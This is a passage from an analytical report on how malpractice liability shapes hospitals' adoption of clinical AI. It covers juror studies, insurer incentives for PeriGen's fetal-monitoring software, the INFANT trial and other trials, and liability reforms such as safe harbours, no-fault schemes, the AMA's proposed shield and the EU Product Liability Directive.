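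Hospitals may attract more blame too. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury involving AI than for one involving a doctor alone, and said they were more likely to complain and sue. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust*, a companion study found that people blamed the hospital less when the doctor combined the AI's output with an independent assessment than when the doctor had only a limited role. This resembles the benefit of reading a scan twice, although here the AI had contributed to the injury, whereas in Bernstein's cases it was right.

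### Buying less, or obeying more

These results could be a reason for hospitals not to buy AI. A missed diagnosis is harder to defend if the AI caught the problem, and a matching miss by the AI gives the defence only limited help. Unlike the device that helped only the invented hospital's defence, AI might leave the hospital worse off in court. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, says doctors may avoid consulting AI in uncertain cases because they would be exposed to liability if they then departed from its advice. One of the ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation.

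But the experiments only cover cases where the patient has already been injured. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's total risk also depends on how often patients are injured, and a useful tool should prevent some injuries. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 100 bleeds that all lead to trials, and treat the share of Bernstein's participants who sided with the patient as the chance of losing. Without AI, the hospital loses 56 cases. If AI flags 80 of the 100 bleeds, the 20 it misses lead to 10 losses. If radiologists reject all 80 flags, those cases add 58 losses, for a total of 68. If they act on 17 of the flags, the total falls just below 56.

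A hospital therefore benefits overall if its radiologists act on just over a fifth of the correct flags. The calculation leaves out any mistakes the AI causes and any greater willingness to sue when AI is involved, both of which would raise that threshold. Radiologists may also fall short of it if they have stopped paying attention to the software. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Doctors can still recheck a scan because of a flag they don't trust. But if they ignore the tool, the hospital has paid for software whose flags a patient's lawyer can use as evidence.

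Doctors who have the tool may instead follow it to be safe. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that if a radiologist wrongly disagrees with AI, "this will be used against you". If three-quarters of flags are false, acting on all of them means three unnecessary follow-ups for every bleed found. A false alarm could also delay t-PA for a stroke patient, and the drug works best when given early. None of Bernstein's cases involved a patient harmed in this way, so they cannot show whether jurors would be equally hard on a radiologist who followed a false flag.

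There is little direct evidence that liability makes doctors defer to AI. In Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), 96 Chinese doctors diagnosed ten written cases, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and decided whether to change their own. Doctors who had read that they bore full responsibility agreed with the AI less often than those who had read that they shared responsibility equally with its developers. The first group's final diagnoses were right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent for doctors who had read no statement about responsibility. Doctors whom the system reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI did best, at 71.7 percent.

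Each group had only 24 doctors, and none of them faced a real lawsuit. A general statement of responsibility also differs from a specific penalty for rejecting AI. Still, the experiment found no sign that making doctors fully responsible pushes them to follow the software. In the studies of defensive imaging, legal pressure usually changed testing only modestly, so jurors' attitudes to AI seem unlikely to cause a large rise in follow-up scans.

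None of the experiments tests whether jurors would blame a hospital for not having AI, which is the fear that would lead a hospital to buy it. In Bernstein's version without AI, participants heard nothing about the technology, so they did not hear a lawyer argue that the hospital should have had software that would have caught the bleed. Tacconelli and colleagues state that their results do not address whether hospitals should adopt such tools on liability grounds. A hospital manager could misread the 72.9 percent as a reason to avoid AI, or the ratings for accepting its advice as a reason to buy it.

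### From a vignette to a verdict

More than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when no AI was involved. Patients won less often than that in the real trials Peters reviewed, even when the evidence of negligence was strong. The percentages in these experiments therefore predict verdicts poorly, though the differences between versions may still be informative.

Real jurors also deliberate, which could shrink or enlarge the effect of an AI flag. Suppose juries of 12 people like Bernstein's participants always adopted the view that at least seven of them held at the start. The patient would win in about 56 percent of juries when no AI was involved and about 92 percent when the AI had flagged the bleed. Real juries usually need more than a bare majority and hear much more evidence, so the true effect could be far smaller.

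Much of that evidence would come from expert witnesses. The radiologist's expert could explain why a sensible colleague would dismiss the AI's flag, and the patient's expert could reply that the AI finds 96 percent of bleeds. Bernstein's participants saw at most one error rate, chosen by the researchers, whereas opposing lawyers would each choose the figure that helped their client. The German doctors' ratings averaged 0.67 points higher than the American public's across all versions, which suggests that professionals judge more leniently. But an American jury hears an expert from each side and has to decide which to believe.

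Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter because both sides negotiate according to what they expect a jury to do. On a $2 million claim, raising the patient's expected chance of winning from 56.3 to 72.9 percent would add about $330,000 to the value of the case. Lawyers would pay that much more only if they believed these percentages, and the high support for patients in the version without AI is a reason to discount the figures.

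*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. English judges decide such cases without a jury, so the German doctors' ratings may be a better guide to their rulings than the American public's.

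## AI now sold as protection against malpractice claims

Obstetrics is the best place to look for hospitals buying AI out of fear of lawsuits, because a software company and several malpractice insurers have openly linked buying AI to the risk of being sued. The company, PeriGen, sells software that reads fetal monitor tracings, the recordings that opposing experts argue over in birth-injury trials. Its customers are adding AI to electronic fetal monitoring, which itself spread without evidence that it prevents deaths or cerebral palsy.

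### What insurers have offered

On 26 January 2010, PeriGen announced that Beazley, a malpractice insurer at Lloyd's of London, would charge hospitals less if they installed PeriGen's products (PeriGen, 2010). The products monitored the baby and prompted bedside staff with advice from clinical guidelines. Nat Cross, who led Beazley's healthcare liability team, said that insurers often set prices based on past claims, whereas Beazley wanted to reward "proven" technologies that might lower future ones. PeriGen said its products reduced malpractice claims and repaid their cost in under two years, but it cited no study and did not give the size of the discount.

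The company also said that more than 100 North American hospitals already had its products. If so, Beazley's discount cannot explain those purchases.

In July 2019 Beazley went further and agreed to help distribute PeriWatch Vigilance, an AI warning system for labour wards, to its American hospital clients, according to PeriGen (2019). Hospitals could also include the software in Beazley's Quality Indicator Return Premium programme, which discounts a hospital's premium if it meets safety goals the two have agreed on by the end of the policy period. Five months earlier, Sheehan (2019) reported in *Beazley discounts $10mn in premiums for U.S hospitals* that more than 50 clients had benefited since 2007 and that the discounts had passed $10 million. That is roughly $200,000 per client over up to 12 years, for goals that ranged from fewer infections to shorter hospital stays. PeriGen did not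 say how many hospitals expected to earn a discount with its software.

The hospital keeps the discount whatever happens to its claims afterwards. Beazley is therefore rewarding safety work in general, perhaps partly to attract and keep clients, so the programme is weak evidence that the insurer expects any one tool to prevent lawsuits.

IronHealth (2020), the malpractice unit of the insurer Ironshore, made a similar offer, letting clients spend the risk-management funds it gives them on PeriWatch Vigilance at a favourable price. In September 2023 PeriGen (2023) announced financial incentives for members of American Legal Connections, a group of health systems, law firms and insurers. It said that five of the ten largest American malpractice verdicts in the first seven months of that year concerned births, and each exceeded $30 million.

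PeriGen has since added LaborWatch, which notifies hospital leaders when a labour crosses a safety limit the hospital has set. In an announcement carried by IT Digest, PeriGen pitches it to the managers who deal with the consequences when a birth goes wrong, and promises that fewer such cases will surprise them.

These offers are vaguer than the 15 to 20 percent discounts that helped spread the pulse oximeter. PeriGen's announcements include no discount rates, no count of the hospitals that accepted an offer, and no claims figures from before and after.

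### The INFANT trial

Obstetricians often disagree about the same fetal heart-rate tracing, and tired or inexperienced staff can miss a change. The case for the software is that it reads every tracing by the same rules all night. According to PeriGen's *Fetal and Maternal Early Warning System*, PeriWatch Vigilance uses machine learning to recognise heart-rate patterns and contractions, follows the mother's vital signs and the progress of labour, and alerts staff when any of these passes a limit. The company says its algorithms for reading the fetal heart rate are the only ones the FDA has cleared.

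A consistent reading helps the baby only if the pattern means something and somebody acts on it in time. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested whether computerised readings help, using a different product made by K2 Medical Systems in Plymouth, England. Between January 2010 and August 2013, 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland recruited women whose doctors or midwives had already decided on continuous monitoring. A computer randomly assigned half of them to have the software running as well. The software marked worrying patterns with a blue, yellow or red alert but did not advise staff what to do.

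The researchers analysed 46,042 women. A poor outcome meant that the baby died during labour or in its first 28 days, had brain injury, or spent at least 48 hours in the neonatal unit with signs of harm from birth. This happened to 172 of 23,263 babies with the software and 171 of 23,351 without it, or 0.7 percent in each group. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, with a 95 percent interval from 0.82 to 1.25. The software might have prevented about one poor outcome in every 1,000 births or caused about two, and the best estimate is that it made no difference. Development at age two was also similar in the two groups, according to questionnaires completed by the parents of 6,707 children.

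A panel of specialists then judged the care in 71 cases in which a baby had done badly and its cord blood was acidic, a sign of oxygen shortage. They thought better care might have prevented the harm in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. Avoidable injuries are the most likely to lead to a successful lawsuit, and the software was supposed to make them rarer. The trial's planners wrote in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* that it would be useful to explore the effect on litigation. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the software reduced avoidable injuries.

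The alerts could also help plaintiffs in court. Among women whose tracing set off any alert, the typical labour had seven blue alerts, two yellow and one red. More than 99 percent of the babies in the trial avoided a poor outcome, so most red alerts came before a birth that went well. But a lawyer for an injured child would often find a red alert in the record.

PeriGen can fairly reply that INFANT tested a competitor's software. NIHR Evidence, which summarises research for the trial's public funder, notes that the K2 system considered only the heart rate and ignored other information, such as how fast labour was progressing. It adds that the same staff cared for women in both groups and may have learned from the alerts, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The trial gave staff no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal tracing, so it may have tested better detection without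 better responses. Even so, K2's product was based on much the same reasoning as PeriGen's, and that reasoning had seemed just as sensible before the trial.

### Other trials of computerised reading

Health Technology Wales' *AI assisted electronic fetal monitoring* (2025), a short survey of the evidence for the Welsh health service, found four randomised trials. Like INFANT, a British trial of 7,730 women and a very small Italian one found no difference in outcomes. The fourth, a Bulgarian trial of 720 women, reported less oxygen shortage, fewer caesareans and fewer admissions to intensive care with computer help. It recruited women between 2008 and 2011, and Health Technology Wales doubts that its results would apply in Wales. Such broad benefits in a small trial are also hard to reconcile with INFANT, which was more than 60 times larger and found none.

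Neither of the two large trials used PeriGen's software. A separate analysis of the INFANT data found that the K2 system had no effect on health service costs.

The other research mostly concerns accuracy. Health Technology Wales describes a review of 40 studies, all of which ran software on tracings that hospitals had already collected. Across the studies, the software recognised 63 to 100 percent of abnormal tracings and correctly passed 66 to 98 percent of normal ones.

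A better detection rate can mean little if false alarms also rise. In one study of 3,239 records, an AI model caught 53 percent of the babies in trouble, compared with 13 percent for doctors, but its false-positive rate was 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for doctors. If that rate is the share of healthy babies flagged, the model was more likely to flag a healthy baby than one in trouble.

AI has advanced since the trials recruited their patients, and a newer system might do better. Health Technology Wales noted that most newer algorithms do not seem to have reached clinical testing, and its search in July 2025 found no trials in progress. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, now lists one called ORACLE-AI, which randomly assigns first-time mothers to care with or without a machine-learning dashboard in their records. It mainly tests whether unplanned caesareans are no more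 common with the dashboard. The trial is at a single hospital, which is unlikely to have enough births to show whether the software prevents brain injuries.

### Studies of PeriGen's own software

Hospitals have studied PeriGen's software by comparing births before and after they introduced it. Lowery, De Leon and colleagues (2022), in *OB HUB*, described a pilot at two hospitals in Denver. Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death*, studied a maternity hospital in Malawi. PeriGen also promotes *Unexpected Term Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Admissions* by Martin, Price-Haywood and colleagues (2023), a study of remote monitoring at five hospitals in Louisiana's Ochsner Health group.

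| Study | Births | Harm to babies | Caesareans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 4,989 | 2 needed cooling after, 6 before (could be chance) | 29.2% after, 27.9% before (could be chance) |
| Ochsner | 19,392 | No significant change in intensive-care admissions after adjustment | Odds 8% lower |
| Malawi | 7,926 | 8 deaths after, 44 before | 12.6% after, 10.5% before |

The two Denver hospitals set up a room next to one of their labour wards, where experienced nurses watched tracings from both. The software highlighted any worrying pattern that had lasted 30 minutes. If the notes recorded no response from staff, the nurse phoned the bedside. The main measure was the use of cooling, which lowers a newborn's temperature to limit brain damage after oxygen shortage.

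The fall from six cooled babies to two was encouraging but too small to rule out chance, as Lowery's team acknowledged. The share of babies with moderately acidic cord blood rose from 1.2 to 1.7 percent, which could also be chance. Even a real improvement might have come from the extra nurses, who averaged 19 years' experience in labour and delivery. Nearly 79 percent of the nurses who answered a survey said the service had made the ward safer, but 69 percent of the midwives and doctors saw no improvement.

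The Ochsner result is weaker than PeriGen's description of it. Babies born under remote monitoring had 14 percent lower odds of unexpected admission to intensive care. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the mothers, the gap shrank to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. PeriGen's *Research* lists the study under a line stating that the system "reduces" these admissions. The fall in caesareans persisted after the adjustment.

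The most impressive figures come from a hospital in Malawi. Stillbirths during labour fell from 15 in the six months before the software arrived to 1 in the six months after, and early newborn deaths fell from 29 to 7. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, but something other than the software might. Only four of the hospital's nine labour rooms had the software, yet deaths fell by more than 80 percent across the whole hospital. The software could have caused the whole drop only if staff had sent nearly all the women at risk to those four rooms.

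The hospital also had obstetricians available around the clock, which is rare there, and the project trained staff to recognise abnormal tracings and call a senior doctor. The study compares this package with the hospital's previous monitoring. PeriGen supplied the software and technical help, while other organisations provided the money. Continuous electronic monitoring may well save lives where one midwife looks after many women, but the study is poor evidence about an American ward where almost every woman already has a monitor.

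### Why a hospital might buy it anyway

A hospital that pays its own claims can justify buying the software without proof that it works. The Denver pilot had a six-month budget of $385,000, including nurses' pay, which comes to about $150 per birth or $770,000 a year. Avoiding one $2 million payment every 2.6 years would cover that. The two hospitals were cooling about 12 babies a year before the pilot, so the service would break even by preventing or helping to defeat one such claim for every 31 babies cooled. Avoiding one $30 million verdict would cover 39 years of the service.

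No study of this software has come close to ruling out a benefit that small, and INFANT could not rule one out for its rival. But if records of ignored alerts led to one extra $2 million payment every 2.6 years, the hospital would lose as much as it had hoped to save.

Financial pressure on hospitals has been growing. CRICO (2026), the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, analysed obstetric claims closed between 2020 and 2025 and found that more claims were ending in a payment and that payments were rising. MCIC's *Affordability and Availability of Medical Professional Liability Insurance* (2026) cites data from the insurance broker Marsh on 31 large health systems. Between 2020 and 2025, the liability cover available to hospitals fell by a third, and the average retention, the part of a claim that the hospital pays before its insurance starts, rose by 53 percent. A larger retention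 gives hospitals more to gain from avoiding claims, even when an insurer offers no discount.

### What buyers say

Hospitals rarely mention lawsuits when they explain these purchases. NYC Health + Hospitals (2026), the city's public hospital system, announced in March that it was spending $2.75 million on PeriWatch Vigilance for all 11 of its hospitals. It cited safety, consistency and better care for Black and Brown women. It also said that another American health system had cut unexpected complications in full-term babies by 12 percent with PeriGen's system, but it did not name the health system or describe the comparison.

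Public announcements are poor evidence of why hospitals buy safety equipment, since no hospital would advertise that it did so to help defend itself against lawsuits. Documents written for other professionals are slightly better evidence. Lowery's team mentions that 40 percent of obstetric claims at one insurer alleged mismanaged labour, so they were thinking about liability. But they say the project began because both hospitals had recently had a bad outcome that they blamed on poor handling of a tracing, at a time when experienced nurses were leaving.

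*Challenges Integrating Artificial Fetal Monitoring Intelligence to Improve Patient Safety* (Sapienza, Valderrama and Genow, 2024) describes a similar case at eight campuses of NewYork-Presbyterian, a large private hospital group. The stated goal was to prevent injuries and deaths. Five months after the first campus switched the software on in March 2023, staff were making little use of it. Some distrusted its colours, and some nurses felt it reduced their autonomy. Managers then made it part of the twice-daily team meeting and the three-hourly review of tracings, and use increased.

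For those five months many staff ignored the hospital's alerts, which is probably the worst position to defend. During the relaunch, the team reviewed the tracings of newborns who had needed cooling and compared what staff had written with what the software had shown at the time. A hospital can learn a lot from that comparison, but an injured child's lawyer would want to make it too. If NewYork-Presbyterian had bought the software mainly for its value in court, it would have had a strong reason to make sure staff used it from the first day.

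Some of the money has come from donors with no stake in lawsuits. Daily Pilot's *AI fetal tracing technology funded by Hoag Innovators contracts C-section rate* (2025) reports that a doctor at Hoag, a hospital group in Orange County, California, raised nearly $300,000 for PeriGen's software by pitching it to donors in October 2023. Local malpractice costs were low by national standards. Hardiman (2026), in *For the seventh consecutive year, medical liability premiums continue to rise*, gives one insurer's 2025 list price for an obstetrician in Los Angeles and Orange counties as $49,804, the same as in 2016. An obstetrician's premium was $159,537 in Connecticut and $243,988 in Florida. These are doctors' premiums from single insurers, and the hospital's own costs may have changed differently.

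Other hospitals are also adopting remote monitoring before its results are known. At the University of Maryland Medical System, nurses watch tracings remotely. The programme's leaders are enthusiastic, but Vaidya reports for TechTarget that the health system still needs outcome data to confirm its early impressions.

### Where liability slows AI down

Outside obstetrics, the link between malpractice and AI purchases is harder to find. Emory's hospitals in Georgia expanded an AI system that warns staff when a patient may fall, after falls decreased during a pilot, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). Falls in hospital can lead to lawsuits, but the pilot results are reason enough to expand. They are also more evidence than hospitals had for many of the technologies in earlier sections when they bought them, although falls can drop during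 a pilot because staff are paying more attention.

Insurers can discourage AI as well as subsidise it. Policies that cover only FDA-approved AI help PeriGen, which has clearance. But Bayesian Health announced in May 2026 that its product was the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to obtain clearance. If that is right, these policies would not previously have covered a hospital's use of any such monitor. They exclude unreviewed software but do not require evidence that patients benefit.

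Liability is a larger obstacle for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told an October 2026 conference that hospitals and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control the agents and answer for their mistakes. Anderson explains in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that in most states the hospital or doctor is liable when a patient is harmed, whether or not AI was involved. Hospitals are particularly worried about using agents for high-risk tasks, where staff may not know why the agent acted as it did, and about agents exposing patients' records.

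This is one well-placed person's description, and it does not show how many purchases hospitals have refused. But hospitals have a clear incentive to refuse agents. A hospital that installs PeriWatch Vigilance keeps a nurse and a doctor between the software and the patient, and it was already liable for their decisions. With an agent, it would be liable for the mistakes of a system that its staff might not be able to check. Anderson thinks developers may start to share the risk, and mentions Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance.

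### How much of the uptake liability explains

PeriGen and its insurance partners clearly believe that fear of lawsuits helps sell obstetric software. They have kept selling it that way since the INFANT trial was published in 2017, through Beazley's distribution deal, IronHealth's offer and the American Legal Connections incentives. INFANT tested a different product, but none of the partners waited for a similar trial of PeriGen's.

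The evidence from hospitals suggests that liability plays a smaller role in adoption. PeriGen says more than 100 hospitals had its products before Beazley offered its discount. Beazley's discounts averaged perhaps $200,000 per client over many years, less than the cost of six months of the Denver service. The hospitals that have explained their decisions cite recent injuries, inexperienced staff and inequality between patients.

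The two motives are also hard to separate here. A birth injury harms the child and usually costs the hospital money, so a manager who thinks the software prevents injuries has both reasons to buy it. The difference would be visible only if a good trial showed that PeriWatch Vigilance does not prevent injuries and hospitals kept it for its value in court, as some obstetricians say they do with the fetal monitor itself.

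Fear of lawsuits probably leads some hospitals to buy AI sooner for obstetrics, where claims are unusually expensive, but explains little of its uptake elsewhere. California offers a test of the obstetrics claim because in January 2023 it raised its cap on awards for pain and suffering from $250,000 to $350,000, with yearly increases to $750,000 over the next decade. If liability drives these purchases, Californian maternity wards should start buying the software faster than wards in states whose law has not changed. Hoag's doctor made her pitch nine months after the cap rose, but one hospital spending donors' money does not show a trend.

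## Changing the liability rules

Caps on damages have had small and inconsistent effects on testing, but some states and countries have made larger changes to their liability rules. They have let doctors cite a written guideline as a defence, changed whose practice counts as the standard of care, or moved whole classes of injury out of the courts.

By Galasso and Luo's reasoning, a reform that equally lowers the legal risk of using an unproven tool and of not using it may reassure doctors but does not favour either choice. A reform that protects only doctors who use the tool makes it more attractive, whether or not it helps patients.

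### Maine's guideline defence

Maine ran the best-known test of a guideline safe harbour. Its legislature approved a demonstration project in 1990, and doctors drew up 20 guidelines for anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and radiology. One described when an emergency doctor could skip a neck x-ray after an accident. From 1992, doctors who joined the project could defend a lawsuit by showing they had followed the relevant guideline. Patients' lawyers could not use the guidelines against them.

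That last rule dealt with a real problem. In 1995, Andrew Hyams, Troyen Brennan and colleagues reviewed 259 malpractice claims and found 17 that involved guidelines. The guideline helped the patient's case in 12 of them and the doctor's in 4.

Maine's doctors raised the defence in only one case, and state officials found no measurable effect on the number of claims, the cost of settling them or insurance premiums. In 2014, Allen Kachalia and colleagues similarly found that a safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in about 1 percent of 266 past claims in Oregon. Many lawsuits depend on questions a guideline does not settle, such as whether a surgeon slipped or someone failed to pass on a message.

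These results concern claims. A defence that doctors never use in court could still make them feel safe enough to order fewer tests, but it is unclear whether that happened in Maine.

A safe harbour should matter most when the patient's complaint is that the doctor failed to do something. Merenstein's training programme lost $1 million after he followed the national guidelines on PSA screening. A rule like Maine's, with those guidelines on its list, would have given the programme a defence that did not depend on what other Virginia doctors did. Such a rule could also protect an obstetrician who listens to the baby's heart at intervals instead of monitoring it continuously, and so reduce lock-in.

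But a safe harbour could also speed up adoption, because it protects doctors who do what the guideline recommends. A safe harbour for the American anaesthetists' early standard on oximeters, for example, would have protected only the doctors who followed that standard.

Hospitals may soon have a looser form of legal protection for using AI. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing for hospital lawyers, describes a voluntary certificate from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The firm thinks the certificate may be useful as evidence in a lawsuit. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI rather than how well any product works, so a hospital could hold one while using a tool that does nothing for patients.

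### From local to national standards

Changing the standard of care seems to have affected how doctors practice more than limiting awards has. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied states that dropped the traditional "locality rule". As Frakes explains in an appendix, the rule judged doctors by the practice of other local doctors and required patients to find a local doctor to testify, which was hard because few doctors want to testify against their peers.

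When states began holding doctors to a national standard, the gap between state and national rates of use for various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent. If doctors nationally used a procedure on 20 percent of patients, a state's rate of 30 percent would fall to between 25 and 27 percent, and a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 15 percent.

The states chose when to change their rules, so something else may have changed at the same time. National journals and training were also making practice more uniform, but they should have affected the states that kept the locality rule too.

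The finding is good evidence that doctors respond to what the law requires, but it does not show that patients benefit, because the doctors moved towards the national average, which may be wrong. If 85 percent of births nationally involved a fetal monitor and 65 percent did in one state, a similar response would raise that state's figure to between 71 and 75 percent. A national standard would have helped spread the monitor to the places that used it least. It would do the same for AI if hospitals in most of the country had already adopted it, but would hold AI back in a state that used it more than the others.

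Frakes and Jena argue that liability has had a limited effect on the quality of care because the law mostly requires doctors to do what their profession already does. They found signs that doctors respond more when the clinical standard changes. If so, the American Law Institute's new standard could matter more than further caps on damages, but only where courts use it to question customary practice. A jury that hears only what most hospitals do will reach much the same verdict under the new standard as under the old one.

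### Compensation without fault

Virginia passed the first American no-fault law for birth injuries in 1987, after insurers stopped accepting new obstetricians, and Florida followed in 1988. In both states a fund pays for the care of a baby who suffers a severe brain or spinal cord injury from a lack of oxygen or physical force during birth. The family does not have to prove negligence but normally gives up the right to sue. Hospitals and participating doctors pay into the fund.

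These laws cover too few injuries to remove the defensive reason for fetal monitoring. In principle, an obstetrician who listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals would no longer risk a multimillion-dollar verdict if the baby suffered brain damage. But Florida's fund has accepted only a few hundred children in more than 30 years, roughly a dozen a year. The state has over 200,000 births a year, so if oxygen shortage during labour causes between one and four cases of cerebral palsy in every 10,000 births, it should see 20 to 80 new cases annually.

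Florida families can also sue if nobody told the mother about the fund before the birth. When Studdert and colleagues examined the scheme after a decade, families were still taking many serious birth-injury claims to court. A doctor cannot know during labour which route a family will take, so has little reason to change how they monitor it.

There is no sign that Florida's obstetricians became less cautious. They deliver about 36 percent of babies by caesarean, compared with 32 percent nationally. The comparison is crude, because mothers' age and health and the mix of hospitals also affect the rate. Florida's rate might also have been even higher without the fund.

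Sweden and New Zealand offer a stronger test because their schemes cover medical injuries generally. Since 1975 Swedish patients have been able to claim from an insurance scheme if an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury. They don't have to show that anyone was careless, and a separate body handles discipline. New Zealand has barred lawsuits for compensation over personal injury since 1974 and pays injured people from a public fund.

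If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for surgery during labour, caesareans should be rare in both Sweden and New Zealand. Doctors perform them in fewer than 20 percent of births in Sweden but in about 30 percent in New Zealand, close to the American rate. The gap between Sweden and New Zealand is larger than the gap between New Zealand and the United States, so the compensation system cannot explain much of the variation.

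Swedish obstetricians also adopted electronic monitoring without American-style litigation, and a Swedish company later developed a more elaborate monitor, STAN, which analyses the electrical signal from the baby's heart as well as its rate. A Swedish trial of 4,966 women found in 2001 that fewer babies had a dangerous build-up of acid in their blood when staff used STAN, but an American trial of 11,108 women found no benefit in 2015. Hope and professional interest were enough for the company to develop the monitor and for hospitals to use it.

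No-fault compensation does not end defensive medicine either. New Zealand patients can still complain about a doctor, and Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey found in interviews that doctors there practised more defensively after a complaint. Fang and colleagues' finding that distress matters more than money would explain this, since an inquiry can frighten a doctor even if it cannot cost her money.

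The Swedish scheme does help people learn from mistakes. Researchers used its files to identify common faults in labour care. The insurer has also worked with doctors and midwives on a programme to make births safer, which included training in how to read tracings. This work improved how staff used the monitor but did not examine whether most women needed it.

A no-fault fund for AI would need to cover more than injuries caused by using AI. Otherwise it would protect doctors who used the software from lawsuits but not those who didn't. A general scheme like Sweden's protects both groups.

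### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, called for new federal and state laws on AI. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the resulting harm.

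Supporters of the shield argue that doctors often cannot catch the software's mistakes. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment without having seen all the laboratory results, and the doctor might have no way to check. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they do not control much of the software's design and installation. According to Tanner, the association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

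That principle is reasonable, but the organisation proposing it has a stake in the change because its members would no longer pay. In an AMA survey described by HIT Consultant (2026), doctors named clear liability rules as their highest regulatory priority for AI, and 85 percent wanted a say in decisions to adopt it.

Whether the shield would encourage the use of unproven tools depends on how common they already are. Suppose 1,000 doctors negligently injure seven patients a year in ways that software cannot affect. An AI tool would prevent three other injuries by catching missed diagnoses but cause three new ones by misleading doctors, so patients suffer ten injuries either way. Suppose also that courts excuse doctors who go without AI while it is rare, but blame them for missed diagnoses once it is customary. The table shows how many injuries the doctors would be liable for under these invented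 figures.

| How common AI is | Law | Doctors without the tool | Doctors with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Present law | 7 | 10 |
| Rare | Shield for users | 7 | 7 |
| Customary | Present law | 10 | 10 |
| Customary | Shield for users | 10 | 7 |

While AI is rare, the shield removes a legal reason to avoid it. Once AI is customary, the shield makes using it legally safer for doctors than not using it, even though the tool does nothing for patients overall. Custom might eventually protect doctors who follow bad advice from a trusted system anyway, in which case the shield gives them the same protection sooner.

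Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the shield to tools that have been shown to improve patient outcomes, so users of this tool would get no protection. Or they could extend the shield to doctors who reasonably decline an unproven tool, which would bring both groups down to seven.

The AMA could draw on its own documents to support either condition. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a June 2026 AMA policy that requires medical AI to have auditable data showing that it is safe and effective. The AMA's brief on state policy also lists liability for not using AI among the questions that legislators should address. But the shield that Bettelheim describes depends on the doctor using the product as intended. The company decides what the intended use is, and a doctor can meet that condition even if the product is useless.

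The insurance requirement would partly offset this. A company whose software often injured patients would pay higher premiums and have to raise its prices or improve the product. However, insurers base premiums on expected lawsuits, not on whether the software helps patients. Software that caused many unnecessary follow-up tests would be cheap to insure, since patients seldom sue over them.

Publishing the software's error rates could discourage or encourage adoption. The figures would help hospitals reject weak products and help a doctor explain to a jury why she dismissed an alert. They could also help a patient's lawyer argue that the software was better than the doctor who went without it. They would be more useful if companies had to report patient outcomes as well as error rates.

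Making organisations responsible for the tools they require is the part most likely to restrain hospitals. A manager who wanted every radiologist to use an AI system would have to weigh the claims it might prevent against the claims it might cause, and could not leave radiologists to bear the liability for the claims it caused. But a hospital could avoid the rule by buying the software and calling it optional. Radiologists would still have the tool on their screens and might have to explain why they had ignored it.

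Contracts could also undo the reform. The AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, which let a vendor require its customer to cover the vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). If those clauses remained in force, a patient might win a case against the software company but the hospital might still pay.

### Software as a product in Europe

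The European Union has moved in the same direction. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. An injured patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

Proving a defect in AI is hard, as Mello and Guha found in American cases, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

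The directive gives companies a reason to test their software before selling it and to fix it afterwards, since they remain responsible for updates under their control. It does not require them to show that the software improves patients' outcomes. It also does not change the liability of doctors who do not use AI, which still depends on national negligence law. Doctors who use AI can still be liable for their own carelessness, but patients with a good claim against the company may not sue the doctor as well. The directive therefore discourages companies from selling bad tools and may make hospitals slightly more willing to buy AI. It would slow adoption more if companies passed the cost of liability on in their prices.

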